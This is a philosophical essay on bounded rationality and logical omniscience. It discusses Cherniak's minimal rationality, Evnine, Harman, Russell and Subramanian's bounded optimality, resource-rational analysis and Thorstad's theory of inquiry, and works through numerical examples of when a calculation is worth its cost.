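Cherniak's answer would be that on such a theory no behaviour could count against a claim about what someone believes. If the man below the dam stays indoors, he may not believe that it is raining, or he may believe it and draw no conclusion. The assent theorist can reply that we should ask him. But we'd have to take his answer as sincere, and that already assumes something about how his beliefs and desires lead him to act. So it seems that we can't credit a creature with beliefs without some assumption about how it reasons. It is harder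 to say whether that assumption belongs to the concept of belief or to our general knowledge of people. Cherniak places his conditions somewhere between a definition and an ordinary psychological finding, such as the capacity of short-term memory. He thinks they are so central to any theory of belief that a few apparent counterexamples couldn't overturn them.

### Three objections to perfect deduction

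Premise 3 depends on how much perfect reasoning involves. Hintikka's logic of knowledge assumes deductive closure, meaning that a person knows everything that follows from what she knows. Cherniak points out that even someone who always did everything appropriate would need to infer only the consequences that bear on what she wants. The *ideal inference condition* therefore requires only that a believer make all the sound inferences that are apparently appropriate. Cherniak has three objections even to this weaker requirement.

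We don't expect one another to make every inference open to us. People often say that they could have worked out an answer and acted on it if they had only asked themselves a certain question, and we don't conclude that they lacked the beliefs they should have reasoned from. Many people have wanted all their lives to know whether Goldbach's conjecture follows from the axioms of arithmetic and haven't found out, but we still say that they accept the axioms.

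If we applied this condition, we would lose nearly all our ability to predict people. Anyone who met it and had a use for mathematics would find most mathematics trivial, so it would exclude every human being. We can't predict much of what people do from their neurons or their past behaviour, so if we couldn't attribute beliefs to them we would have to give up, which Cherniak calls "a sulk because of human finitude".

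It would also be irrational for a creature with limits to try to meet the ideal standard of rationality, unless it wanted to die. The man below the dam could drown while making sure that each of his decisions, including the order in which he packs the car, was the best one available.

Cherniak rejects the demand for perfect consistency on the same three grounds, arguing against Davidson in particular. Davidson held that making sense of other people requires finding "a great deal of reason and truth in them", a remark Ludwig uses as the epigraph to *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*. Cherniak quotes a similar remark and does not dispute it, since a great deal is less than everything, but he objects that Davidson then argues as if it meant everything. Davidson doubted that we could clearly say what should convince us that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to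 *a*, all at the same time. Cherniak replies that people often speak and act in ways best explained by such circular preferences. The beliefs or preferences in an inconsistent set may be hard to connect, or the person may use them in different situations and never consider them together.

Thagard and Nisbett defend a similar middle position on how to interpret people in *Rationality and Charity*. A principle of charity discourages interpreters from judging others irrational. Thagard and Nisbett argue that the stronger versions of this principle are likely to hinder our understanding of human behaviour, and they support a moderate version that allows such judgments when there is evidence for them.

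Much of Cherniak's argument is compatible with the ideal view of the last section. Smithies and Carr don't claim that people with incoherent credences have no beliefs, so they can accept everything Cherniak says about how we credit people with beliefs and predict what they do. His point that it is irrational to aim at perfection does concern what people should do, but Smithies can again reply that he is judging states, not telling people what to do. Cherniak's objection therefore counts against perfect reasoning as a goal, but much less against using it as a standard for judging states.

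### Ideal gases and phlogiston

A more modest defence of the ideal condition is that it is a useful simplification. Economists have compared the assumption that people maximize utility to the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that collide without losing energy. No gas is exactly like this, but many come close.

Cherniak thinks the comparison fails when the reasoning is hard. Suppose the best action for someone depends on whether the axioms imply Goldbach's conjecture. She has no significant chance of choosing it except by luck, so perfect rationality isn't even roughly true of her. The errors don't disappear in a large group or over a long time either, since there is no better reason to expect a whole scientific community to see every consequence of its beliefs, however long it keeps working. In many situations, he says, the ideal is related to actual people as phlogiston theory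 is to actual gases. Eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist.

He also explains why theorists tend not to notice. A theorist who compares what people do with the best thing they could have done has to work out that best thing himself, and in hard cases he can't, because he has the same kind of limits they do. In practice he compares people with what someone like him could feasibly have worked out, which is much closer to Cherniak's theory than to the ideal one.

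How harsh this verdict is depends on what the simplification leaves out. Someone who ignored the size of the molecules and the attraction between them can add a correction for each to get closer to the real gas. The corrected law describes the same kind of thing in more detail. Ignoring the limits on thinking seems more drastic, because a reasoner without limits never has to choose which question to think about or when to stop. The ideal theory contains nothing about those choices that one could later correct. Carr may be right that standards for people with fewer and fewer limitations approach the ideal norms, but that helps only someone who already has a theory of limited reasoners and wants to know where it leads. Someone who has only the ideal theory can't learn from it which inferences to give up first.

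### How low the minimum can be

If we set the standard of rationality below perfection, Dennett had already asked, "what will guide our choice?" A person might believe none, some or all of the consequences of a belief. Dennett couldn't see what would justify treating any particular selection as the one that goes with having the belief, whether for one person, "for earthlings, or for ten-year-old girls". He also held that the more irrationality we find in something, the less ground we have for crediting it with beliefs at all.

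Cherniak replies that belief is a *cluster concept*, with no single simple test like those that define a bachelor or a prime number. Each useful inference that a creature would make from a supposed set of beliefs counts in favour of its having them. The creature may fail to make any particular one of these inferences, except perhaps a few obvious ones, and still have the beliefs, but it doesn't have them if it makes none.

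This makes the boundary vague, and Cherniak defends the vagueness. To warn a visitor who is about to sit on an antique chair, it is enough to know that the chair is fragile. Finding the exact load it can bear would take too long and wouldn't improve the warning. People who attribute beliefs also have limited time, so a rough claim they can support is often more useful to them than a precise one they can't.

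Cherniak then uses psychology to make the condition less vague. We know roughly which inferences people find easy, and that they combine beliefs more readily when they have them in mind at the same time, a feature of memory that Cherniak (1983) examines further. So we expect people to make the easy inferences first, and we take a failure to make one of these more seriously than a failure to make a hard one. A person can have the beliefs without making an inference that would take a human being longer than the universe will last, provided that she makes enough of the easier ones. Dennett's ten-year-old girls may therefore need a standard of their own, which Cherniak doesn't regard as a problem.

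Cherniak's reply deals well with the charge that anything short of perfection is unintelligible, since we can understand why someone accepts the axioms of arithmetic but has no idea whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. It deals less well with the demand for a cut-off. Psychological theories can rank inferences by difficulty, but the ranking doesn't determine how many of them a believer must make. Cherniak says that these theories help to set the "passing grade" in a way that isn't arbitrary. They do narrow the range of sensible answers, but he has to leave the exact threshold vague.

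The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah worried in 1990 that too little might remain of rationality to characterize an agent. The article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who gets rid of a few inconsistent beliefs, but only on Tuesdays. She meets the wording of the consistency condition in Cherniak's book, that a believer would sometimes eliminate some inconsistencies, but her reasoning is plainly flawed. Psychology helps explain the flaw, because if she notices a flat contradiction on a Wednesday and leaves it alone, she is failing at something people find easy. But the article adds that psychology describes the typical human being, and no actual person is quite typical. If Alice finds an inference obvious that most people would miss, it is unclear whether she must make it or merely may. Cherniak refers to the psychology of the particular subject, which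 suggests that Alice must, though he doesn't discuss such a case.

### Having beliefs and being rational

Cherniak thinks that philosophers, including Dennett and Davidson, have conflated two claims about when someone who believes *p* "must" infer a consequence *q*. He doesn't treat the minimal condition as a lax standard of good reasoning, on which the occasional useful inference is all that rationality requires.

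Cherniak's *descriptive thesis*, the minimal inference condition, is that a person must make some of the apparently useful inferences from her beliefs, in the sense that otherwise she wouldn't have those beliefs. The thesis supports predictions about what she will do, though only in some cases.

His *normative thesis* is much more demanding. To be *pragmatically* rational, a person must make all the feasible sound inferences that, according to her beliefs, would tend to satisfy her desires, and only those. The thesis does not predict whether she will.

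Cherniak describes someone who has shown that *p* implies *q*, has used this result in other proofs, and has now proved *p* as well. He needs *q* to finish another proof but hasn't noticed that he can infer it. He still believes *p*, but he has reasoned badly according to the normative thesis, because the inference was sound, easy and useful to him. Kelly makes the same kind of mistake with the grizzly cub.

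Hintikka would call every missed consequence indefensible. Cherniak replies that soundness is only one of three conditions an inference must meet before a person is required to make it. The inference must also be feasible for her, since in his view nobody is obliged to do what she can't, and it must appear useful to her. Most of the inferences a person could make at any moment would do nothing for her, and someone who insisted on making them all would waste what he thinks would probably be a short life. His normative thesis therefore requires a person to make all, and only, the inferences that meet the three conditions.

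Cherniak arranges the conditions in nested groups. The table lists them from outermost to innermost, with examples for the man below the dam.

| Inferences from a person's beliefs | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All inferences, good and bad | None | "It is raining, so the dam will hold" |
| All sound inferences | Deductive closure | "It is raining, so it is raining or it is Tuesday" |
| All sound inferences that appear useful | Ideal inference condition | The minute the water will reach his door, if this follows from what he knows but would take him a month to work out |
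| All of these that are also feasible for him | Normative inference condition | "The dam will break, so I should leave" |
| Some of the feasible and useful ones, with more required from the beliefs he has in mind | Minimal inference condition | Enough conclusions like the last one, on this or other subjects |
| No inferences | Assent theory | He would say that it is raining, and nothing follows |

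Cherniak's normative condition is itself a kind of ideal. He calls meeting it "perfect" pragmatic rationality, and he concedes that people generally don't manage it because they are forgetful and careless. Making it a condition for having beliefs would again exclude human beings, though less drastically than the ideal inference condition would. Unlike Smithies, Cherniak builds some human limits into the ideal, so he faces Carr's question about which limits to forgive. He excuses the man who can't settle Goldbach's conjecture and faults the man who overlooks *q*, although limited memory is as much a part of the finitary predicament as limited time. He could say that the man could have avoided overlooking *q* on that occasion, because nothing prevented him from putting *p* and its implication together. But the normative condition requires people to avoid every lapse of this sort, and no one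 can do that, even if each lapse is avoidable on its own.

The word "all" causes a further difficulty. Suppose a woman has an hour before a meeting, enough time to work out any one of ten useful things. Each inference is feasible, but all ten together are not. To get a sensible verdict, we have to count an inference as useful only if it is worth the time it takes, given what else she could do with that time. Cherniak seems to want this, since he says that an inference may be unreasonable when it keeps a person from something obviously more valuable. But his formula doesn't include this condition or any way of weighing one inference against another.

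### Whether every believer must make the same inferences

The minimal condition requires a believer to make some inferences but doesn't specify which. In 1981 Cherniak left open whether there are inferences that every believer must be able to make, such as *modus ponens*, the step from "if A then B" and A to B. According to Evnine (2001), in *The Universality of Logic*, by the time of the book Cherniak had come to regard it as a purely empirical question which inferences a creature finds easy. On this view, each creature or species has a feasibility ordering, a ranking of inferences by how hard they are for it, and one creature's ordering could be the reverse of another's. A creature could then be good at advanced logic but unable to infer A from "A and B".

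Evnine thinks that other philosophers accepted this conclusion much too quickly, and he names Alvin Goldman, Stephen Stich and Barry Stroud among those who cite Cherniak's work with approval. He knows of few explicit arguments against it. One is a 1994 article by Biro and Ludwig on whether there are more than minimal *a priori* limits on irrationality, meaning limits we could know about without doing experiments. Evnine himself argues that any rational creature must have certain specific logical abilities.

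Cherniak doesn't try to define rationality, because philosophers disagree about what it is. He lists some things that a rational creature plausibly does and argues that they require particular abilities, so anyone who accepts the list is committed to his conclusion.

His clearest case is "and". A rational creature can grasp a theory, in the broad sense in which Stone Age people had theories about the world around them. A theory consists of several claims, and to grasp it is to grasp those claims as one thing. Its claims determine which theory it is. So someone who grasps the theory made up of A and B must see that it contains A, that it contains B, and that A and B together make up the whole theory. These correspond to the basic rules for "and": from "A and B" infer A, from "A and B" infer B, and from A and B taken separately infer "A and B".

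Evnine moves a little fast from belonging to inferring. A woman can know that milk is on a shopping list without inferring anything from the list. To get an inference, Evnine also needs the premise that accepting a theory involves accepting what is in it. That is very hard to deny, since otherwise it is unclear what accepting a theory would be.

For "if", he starts from the ability to make inferences with some understanding of what one is doing, which a calculating machine lacks. Anyone who understands an inference sees that the conclusion holds on condition that the premises do, and so has some notion of "if" that obeys *modus ponens*, though it needn't be the one in logic textbooks, which many people find difficult. For "or", he starts from deliberation, which is choosing among alternatives that exclude one another. A person wondering about cake and ice cream, who might have both, is really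 choosing among cake alone, ice cream alone and both. And a person deliberating about whether or not to do something needs "not".

Evnine admits that his argument about "not" comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. He also sees no way to prove that every creature able to deliberate can deliberate about whether or not to do a thing, and not only about which of two things to do.

Evnine has to keep the list of required abilities short so that it doesn't exclude people. Logic textbooks allow the step from A to "A or B", but research in the 1970s and 1980s found that many people reject it even after coaching. Evnine treats normal adults as rational by definition, so he can't require this step.

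Cherniak's account offers a way to resist Evnine's argument by treating the concept "and" as a cluster. A creature has the concept if it makes some of the valid inferences with it and rejects some of the invalid ones, so two creatures could share the concept and have no inference in common. Evnine finds this implausibly loose. He adds that it wouldn't save the upside-down logician, because his argument aims to show that a rational creature can make the basic inferences, even if having the concept requires less.

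The argument does seem strong against that particular creature. Someone who does advanced logic surely has theories, and it is hard to describe her proving a theorem from several axioms if she can't infer any one of them from all of them taken together. The argument is much weaker when applied to believers in general. Having beliefs is only one of Evnine's six conditions, and he thinks that among the creatures we know, almost certainly only normal and reasonably mature human beings meet all of them. Cherniak's minimal condition, by contrast, applies to a child who can't talk yet. Davidson argued that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief, and so without the concept of truth. If he was right, some of Evnine's conclusions would extend to every believer. Evnine calls this idea promising but doesn't defend it, and anyone who accepts it will find it hard to credit small children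 with beliefs.

Evnine's short list might still help with a practical problem that Cherniak's account leaves open. The American philosopher W. V. Quine advised translators of an unknown language to "save the obvious", which means not to read the speakers as denying what is obvious. If obviousness depends on psychology, as Cherniak holds, a translator has to decide whose psychology counts. Hers may be nothing like the speakers', and she can't find out what is obvious to them until she can understand them. If Evnine is right, she can start by looking for the few inferences that any creature with theories and choices must make. But he concedes that obviousness in this sense has no degrees, so beyond those few inferences she would still have to learn from the speakers which ones they find easy or hard.

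## The view that how much to reason depends on costs and stakes

Cherniak's normative condition requires a person to make all the feasible inferences that would be useful to her, but it doesn't rank them. If she has an hour before a meeting and ten useful things to work out, she needs to know which are worth the time. Some economists, computer scientists and philosophers treat an inference as an action that takes time, and say that whether she should work something out depends on how much she would gain by knowing it and what else she could do with the time.

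Logic doesn't help a reasoner decide which inferences are worth making. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, sums up the guidance that logic gives as "If it's sound, do it!" But a sound inference that is worth making can have the same form as one that isn't. The difficulty of reaching a conclusion doesn't determine its value either, because some hard conclusions are useless and some easy ones are valuable.

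### When a calculation is worth its cost

Suppose a woman has a list of forty prices, and after a quick look she is 60% confident that they add up to more than $10,000. A friend offers her a choice between a sure $55 and a bet that pays $100 if the total is above $10,000 and nothing otherwise. She can add up the prices before choosing, but the time this would take is worth $5 to her.

If she doesn't add them up, the bet is worth 0.6 × $100 = $60 to her on average, so she prefers it to the $55. If she does, there is a 0.6 chance that the total is high and she collects $100, and a 0.4 chance that it is low and she takes the $55 instead. On average she gets

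0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $55 = $82.

Knowing the total is worth $22 to her and costs $5, so she should do the addition.

If the sure alternative is only $5, she gets $60 on average by betting without adding and 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $5 = $62 by adding first. Knowing the total is now worth $2, so she should bet without adding.

Her credence and the difficulty of the sum are the same in both cases, but the amount she could save by discovering that the bet is a loser differs. Knowing the total only helps her if it changes her choice. When the sure alternative is *s* dollars and *s* is at most 60, she would otherwise bet, so knowing the total is worth 0.4*s*. When *s* is above 60, she would otherwise take the sure money, so knowing the total is worth 0.6(100 − *s*).

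| Sure alternative | Her choice without adding | What knowing the total is worth | Should she add up the prices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | The bet | $2 | No |
| $12.50 | The bet | $5 | It makes no difference |
| $55 | The bet | $22 | Yes |
| $60 | Either | $24 | Yes |
| $95 | The sure money | $3 | No |

The stakes and her chance of success matter too. If the friend divided both payoffs by ten, the $22 would become $2.20 and the sum would no longer be worth doing. If she had only a one-in-five chance of finishing before the offer expired, trying would be worth about $4.40, which is less than it costs. An amateur's chance of settling Goldbach's conjecture is so small that almost no prize would justify the attempt on these grounds. The three-primes claim takes a minute to derive, so even a modest bet justifies thinking about it.

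I. J. Good, the statistician who had noticed by 1950 that coherence demands certainty about theorems, called this way of judging decisions "type II rationality". Ordinary, or type I, rationality means maximizing expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Type II rationality also takes into account the time and effort of thinking. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers a coherent reasoner's expected utility, provided she will make good use of it. This is why no figure in the third column of the table could be negative, and why she would never have a reason to stop thinking if it took no time or effort.

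### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in 1955 that the usual economic model of choice assumes people are capable of far more than they are. Hertwig and Kozyreva list logical omniscience among the assumptions he thought unrealistic. He proposed that people instead *satisfice*, meaning that they decide roughly how good an option has to be, look at options one at a time, and take the first that is good enough.

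*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) describes someone booking a hotel room for a conference. She wants a room under $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and breakfast, and she books the first one that qualifies. This saves a lot of effort, but she might turn down a much better hotel at $100 because it is six miles away, and then pay $149 for one that barely qualifies. She also ignores anything that isn't on her list, such as a rewards program.

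A satisficer can still be doing the best thing overall if looking is costly. Suppose each room is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to her after she has paid for it, and each look costs her $2 of time. Let *r* be the lowest value she will accept. The next room beats *r* with probability (100 − *r*)/100, and by (100 − *r*)/2 on average when it does. She should set *r* where one more look gains her exactly what it costs:

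(100 − *r*)²/200 = 2, so *r* = 80.

If each look costs 50 cents, she should hold out for 90, and if it costs $8, she should accept 60. Here "good enough" has an exact value, which falls as searching becomes more expensive.

Simon would reply that people rarely know how likely the next option is to be a good one. In his model, they raise their aspirations when good options are easy to find and lower them when they aren't. That is a sensible way to search when you know little about the options, but it doesn't guarantee that you will find the right threshold.

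The word "satisficing" has two meanings. For Simon, it is a way of making decisions, and someone who believes in maximizing can recommend it. The philosopher Michael Slote made it a standard for judging decisions, on which an act is right if it is good enough. He imagined a woman who turns down a higher price for her house because a lower one will do, even though the higher price would bring no extra risk or delay. Slote thinks she acts rationally. Thorstad finds it hard to see how turning down the extra money could be rational, since she could give it to charity if she didn't want it. Even so, in the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2024), he lists it as an open problem what people mean when they say that bounded rationality isn't a form of maximizing.

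### Harman's rule against clutter

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman made it a principle of reasoning that we should not clutter our minds. He meant this to cover both remote and obvious consequences of our beliefs, if we have no use for them.

The principle rests on a distinction between implication, which is a relation between sentences, and inference, which is a change in what someone believes. Logic alone doesn't determine which change to make. If a man believes A and notices that A implies B, he might come to believe B, or he might decide that B is absurd and give up A. He might also do neither because he has more important things to think about.

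Harman had three reasons for avoiding clutter. Useless beliefs take time to form, take up space in memory, and make other beliefs harder to find. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment relevant to the third reason. In 1999 Macrae and MacLeod gave people 20 facts about a fictional island and had half the people practise ten of the facts. Those who practised remembered those ten better than those who hadn't, but remembered the other ten worse. This shows that practising some facts can make related facts harder to remember. It is weaker evidence that trivial beliefs make unrelated ones harder to remember.

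Harman used a similar argument against the idea that people should reason with exact degrees of belief. To be ready to revise her credence in a claim whatever she learns, a person needs a probability for each combination of things she might learn. Ten possible pieces of evidence give about a thousand combinations, twenty give about a million, and thirty give about a billion. He concluded that people have to rely mostly on plain beliefs.

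Under his principle, the woman need not believe that snow is white or grass is red. The principle doesn't help her with the digit of π or Goldbach's conjecture, because she is interested in both, and it gives no way to work out how much effort an interest justifies. It also seems to conflict with the idea that we should believe what our evidence supports. Someone who counts the blades of grass on his lawn for no reason has excellent reason to believe that his count is correct, even though it is useless. It would be odd to tell him to doubt it, although we might well say that he shouldn't have counted.

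### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, two computer scientists, applied the idea of limited resources to a whole way of thinking at once. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) they began with a machine *M*, an environment *E* and a measure of how well things go. Each program *l* that can run on *M* makes the machine behave in a certain way in *E*, and so has an expected value, V(*l*, *M*, *E*). A program is *bounded optimal* if

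V(*l*, *M*, *E*) ≥ V(*l*′, *M*, *E*) for every program *l*′ that *M* can run.

This formula includes no separate penalty for thinking. The environment keeps changing while the machine computes, so a slow program loses value by acting too late. A machine with limited memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must be the best.

Bounded optimality is a property of programs, and the best program won't always choose the best act. A chess program that searches every position equally deeply might find a winning move that the bounded optimal program misses, but lose more games overall because it runs out of time. On this view, Kelly's failure to infer that the grizzly put her in danger was bad reasoning only if a better program for a human brain would have made the inference. It probably would have, since the inference takes a second and missing it could kill her.

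Bounded optimal programs are hard to find, because a tiny improvement in speed can disqualify the previous best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets this standard if, in all sufficiently hard cases, it would do at least as well on a machine some fixed number of times faster as any other program does on the original machine.

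For example, suppose a machine has to give its best answer at an unknown deadline. It can run a one-second method, then a two-second method, then a four-second one, doubling the time at each step. Whenever the deadline arrives, the last method to finish will have run for more than a quarter of the total time. If longer methods give better answers, a machine four times as fast using this schedule would do at least as well as the original machine would if it knew the deadline from the start.

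Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use a similar idea in psychology. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) they propose that people use roughly the best mental strategy that their brains can carry out. In a slightly simplified form, their formula for this strategy is

*h*<sup>∗</sup> = the *h* in *H<sub>B</sub>* with the highest value of: expected *u*(result) − expected cost(*t*, *ρ*, *λ*).

*H<sub>B</sub>* is the set of strategies, or heuristics, that brain *B* can execute, and *u*(result) is how good the outcome would be for the person. The cost depends on how long the strategy takes (*t*), which mental resources it uses (*ρ*), and how much those resources would be worth in other uses (*λ*).

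The table applies the formula to three ways of answering a question, for someone whose time is worth 50 cents a minute. A right answer earns the prize and a wrong one earns nothing.

| Strategy | Chance of a right answer | Time | Net value if the prize is $20 | Net value if the prize is $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 60% | None | $12 | $120 |
| Rule of thumb | 85% | 4 minutes | $15 | $168 |
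| Full calculation | 100% | 20 minutes | $10 | $190 |

She should use the rule of thumb for the small prize and do the full calculation for the large one.

Lieder and Griffiths use formulas like this to explain biases. Someone asked when George Washington was born may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and adjust backwards as she thinks of reasons why he must have been older. Each further adjustment takes effort and corrects a smaller error, so eventually another isn't worth making. Her answer will then tend to be too close to 1776 (he was born in 1732). In experiments published in 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues found that this *anchoring bias* shrank when mistakes were heavily penalized and grew when taking time was heavily penalized. This is good evidence that people adjust their effort to the penalties, because a fixed mental defect wouldn't respond in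 that way.

The method can excuse too much, because a theorist can usually find a cost that would make any given mistake worthwhile. Theorists can guard against this by measuring the costs separately and testing new predictions, as the anchoring experiments did. Russell and Subramanian's standard has a similar problem, because it depends on what counts as part of the machine. If we include all of a person's habits, her brain can run only one program, which is automatically the best. The definition of bounded optimality doesn't settle what to include, which is Carr's question about which limitations to forgive.

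### Thorstad's theory of inquiry

In *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Thorstad (2024) develops the idea that thinking uses resources into a general theory of how people with cognitive limits should inquire, where inquiry means the processes that lead them to their beliefs and decisions. He takes this focus on processes from Simon, who distinguished *substantive* rationality, which concerns what people believe and choose, from *procedural* rationality, which concerns how they got there.

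Thorstad summarizes his view, reason-responsive consequentialism, in The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*. On this view, an inquiry is right if and only if it is best, meaning that it promotes the most expected value of all the options, with probabilities taken from the person's total evidence. A driver who checks her tyres before a long journey and finds nothing wrong has done the right thing, even though the check made no difference.

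A person inquires rationally if her inquiry is right and she undertakes it in response to the reasons that make it right. If the woman with the price list adds up the prices only because a coin came up heads, she does the right thing, but not rationally.

Thorstad counts knowledge and understanding as valuable for their own sake, so a mathematician can be right to spend years on Goldbach's conjecture even with no prize on offer. He also judges an inquiry separately from the belief it produces. This lets him say that the man counting grass is irrational to count, though his belief in the resulting number may be rational.

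In The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)*, he gives three criteria that a theory of bounded rationality has to meet:

1. It should tell people how to trade off their limited resources, both within an inquiry and between inquiries and other activities.
2. It should be sensitive to stakes, so that other things being equal we think faster about unimportant matters and more slowly about important ones.
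3. It should explain why many cases of stereotyping are irrational, although stereotypes look a lot like the quick rules that bounded thinkers need.

His theory meets the first two almost by definition. For the third, he compares someone who assumes that a tree in his home town is a pine with someone who assumes that a woman in a boardroom is a secretary. Both rely on a quick generalization. He might defend the assumption about the tree, but he won't defend the one about the woman, because it risks a much more serious harm.

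This suggests an answer to Carr, who asked why we excuse slow calculation but not racial bias when both are widespread human limitations. On Thorstad's theory, they differ in the harm each does and in what correcting it would achieve, so we don't need a convention to separate them. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, says more generally that nothing in his approach depends on convention. But if a stereotype were accurate and did little harm, the theory would seem to permit relying on it, and many people think there would still be something wrong with that.

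Thorstad also uses chess to work out how much logical omniscience rationality requires. Christensen used the game to illustrate an ideal that even the best players fall short of. Thorstad focuses on the fact that the rules settle the best move in every position, but nobody can do the calculation. A player with ten minutes left has to decide how many moves ahead to look, which depends on how much another minute is likely to improve her choice and what she will need that minute for later. He thinks the same considerations determine how many consequences of our beliefs we should work out. The answer therefore differs by situation, which seems right, but this means the view can't provide a general list of required inferences.

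He hopes to show that many apparent mistakes come from good reasoning under limits. Besides anchoring, he discusses a test devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. People see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The right answer is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4, or E alone. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that these choices make sense if people treat the rule as a claim about what usually goes with what. When vowels and even numbers are both rare, turning over the 4 is likely to be more informative than turning over the 7.

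In The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* (2024), Thorstad says that he blames attitudes rather than agents. He doesn't take any of this to show that incoherent beliefs are rational, but he thinks many irrational beliefs could have been avoided only by inquiring irrationally. So he could agree with Smithies that the woman's credence of 0.7 in Goldbach's conjecture is irrational and still hold that she has thought about it exactly as much as she should.

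Thorstad's example of a mother who borrows too much shows why the distinction matters. She uses her limited time and attention to feed her children and keep the lights on. She doesn't think hard enough about a loan, can't repay it, and loses her home. He holds that taking the loan was irrational and that her family can blame her for it, but that she divided her attention rationally. Someone who thinks society owes housing only to people who didn't bring their trouble on themselves has to decide whether to judge her by the loan or by how she divided her attention.

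### Whether the theory asks too much

In a symposium on the book in the online forum Syndicate, Z Quanbeck objects that the theory undermines Thorstad's defence of ordinary reasoners. If an inquiry is rational only when it is the best one available, most inquiries are irrational. People spend hours on celebrity gossip when they could be finding out how to do the most good. Showing that someone estimated Washington's birth year efficiently doesn't show that she should have been thinking about Washington at all. Quanbeck suggests recognizing several kinds of rationality, so that she could be rational in the way she pursues the truth or her own goals, even if she should have been doing something else.

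Thorstad answers two objections separately. The first is that it is hard to tell which inquiry is best. He says every theory that tells people to maximize something has this problem, as do theories that allow exactly one credence in each claim. People can still find *good* inquiries without much trouble, and we could treat rationality as a matter of degree. The second objection is that the theory demands too much sacrifice. Thorstad thinks the demands are often smaller than they look, and that distinguishing several kinds of rationality could make the problem worse. A purely intellectual kind, for example, might require everyone to live like the philosopher Derek Parfit, who ate cold meals and read philosophy while brushing his teeth.

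Thorstad's answer about degrees helps, but it weakens his conclusion. It lets him say that anchoring is a fairly good way to estimate a date, whereas he had wanted to say that it is often fully rational. He can say that only if there was nothing better to think about. A simpler repair would be to hold the question fixed, as Carr does with Kerry's distance from the library, and ask whether anchoring was the best method for someone who was going to estimate the date. That would save the defence of anchoring, and Thorstad's theory could include this less demanding judgment alongside its main one.

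Alexandra Peláez objects that inquiry has standards of its own. Investigating a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time, but someone who does it can still do it well or badly, depending on how she weighs the evidence and chooses her sources. Thorstad doesn't hold that an inquiry can be good or bad *as an inquiry*, but he says his theory is compatible with the idea, because such a standard doesn't settle what the inquirer should do. He also doesn't see why such standards would be specifically about knowledge, since choosing a breakfast cereal has standards of relevance too.

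Jeremy Shipley asks whether the stakes affect belief as well as inquiry. In an example from Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, a passenger hears from a stranger that his train makes all the local stops. The stranger's word seems to be enough for him to believe this if he doesn't much care where the train stops, but not if his career depends on getting off at one of those stops. Shipley thinks that only evidence can count in favour of a belief, but that the stakes can affect how much evidence a belief needs. Thorstad replies that his theory is compatible with both this view and the view that the stakes affect only whether to check. The passenger should do the same thing on either view, so which one is right makes little difference to how much he should reason.

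### The cost of deciding whether to think

The woman with the price list had to calculate that adding up the prices was worth $22, and that calculation also took time. Suppose it cost her $1. When the sure alternative is $55, she comes out well ahead. When it is $5, she spends $1 to learn that she shouldn't spend $5 adding up the prices, and would have done better to bet at once. So she ought to have asked first whether the calculation was worth doing, but answering that question takes time too.

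Thorstad illustrates this regress with the problem of how much to save for retirement. A person first has to choose an amount of money. She can also choose how to think about the amount, which is a second problem with more options, and how to choose a way of thinking, which is a third. If each problem is a more complete description of her situation than the last, there may be no complete description, and so nothing that is rational for her to do.

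Some economists have tried to solve the whole series at once. Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that the problems converge to a limit, though usually only after uncountably many steps. Philippe Mongin found in 2000 that his version had a solution only if the person's deliberation led to the same act whatever the facts were, and such a process hardly counts as deliberation. Even where the mathematics works, it is hard to believe that someone choosing a pension faces uncountably many problems.

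In practice, people stop deliberating at some point. The philosopher Jon Elster thought that at some level one should simply act without deliberating further. Cherniak similarly argued that nobody could start reasoning without habit and instinct. Psychologists have since studied feelings that seem to guide whether people stop or keep reasoning, such as a sense that an answer is shaky and needs checking.

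These mechanisms explain why the regress doesn't paralyse anyone, but not why it is rational to stop where they make us stop. A well-known puzzle shows how they can go wrong. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. There is evidence that people who get it wrong have some sense that they might be mistaken, but give the answer anyway. A mechanism that made them check every quick answer would prevent such errors but waste much effort on answers that were already right. A good mechanism will therefore let some mistakes through, and Thorstad concludes that it can be rational not to check an answer that is itself irrational.

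Another way out is to choose a policy instead of making each choice separately. The table for the price list implies a simple rule, which is to add up the prices only when the sure alternative is between $12.50 and about $92. If the woman takes an hour to work this out, and her time is worth $15 an hour, the rule costs her 1.5 cents per use over a thousand offers. Russell and Subramanian go further and evaluate a whole program, which may contain no reasoning about its own reasoning. But somebody has to find the program, and a designer has limits too. Finding the best program for a machine may be harder than any problem the machine will ever face. Evolution and learning from experience can find good policies without anyone calculating them, but they aren't guaranteed to find the best.

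The third way out is to judge the thinker from outside. For Doyle, a choice is rational if it is in fact the best by the person's own preferences, whether or not she worked this out. A traveller can rationally copy a companion who has similar tastes and knows the place better. Likewise, if the woman bets at once when the sure alternative is $5, she has done the right thing, although she did no calculation. Thorstad's solution also depends on judging from outside. He judges separately whether the act, the thinking that led to it and the choice of how to think were each the best available. None of these judgments requires her to have calculated at the level above, so the regress doesn't begin.

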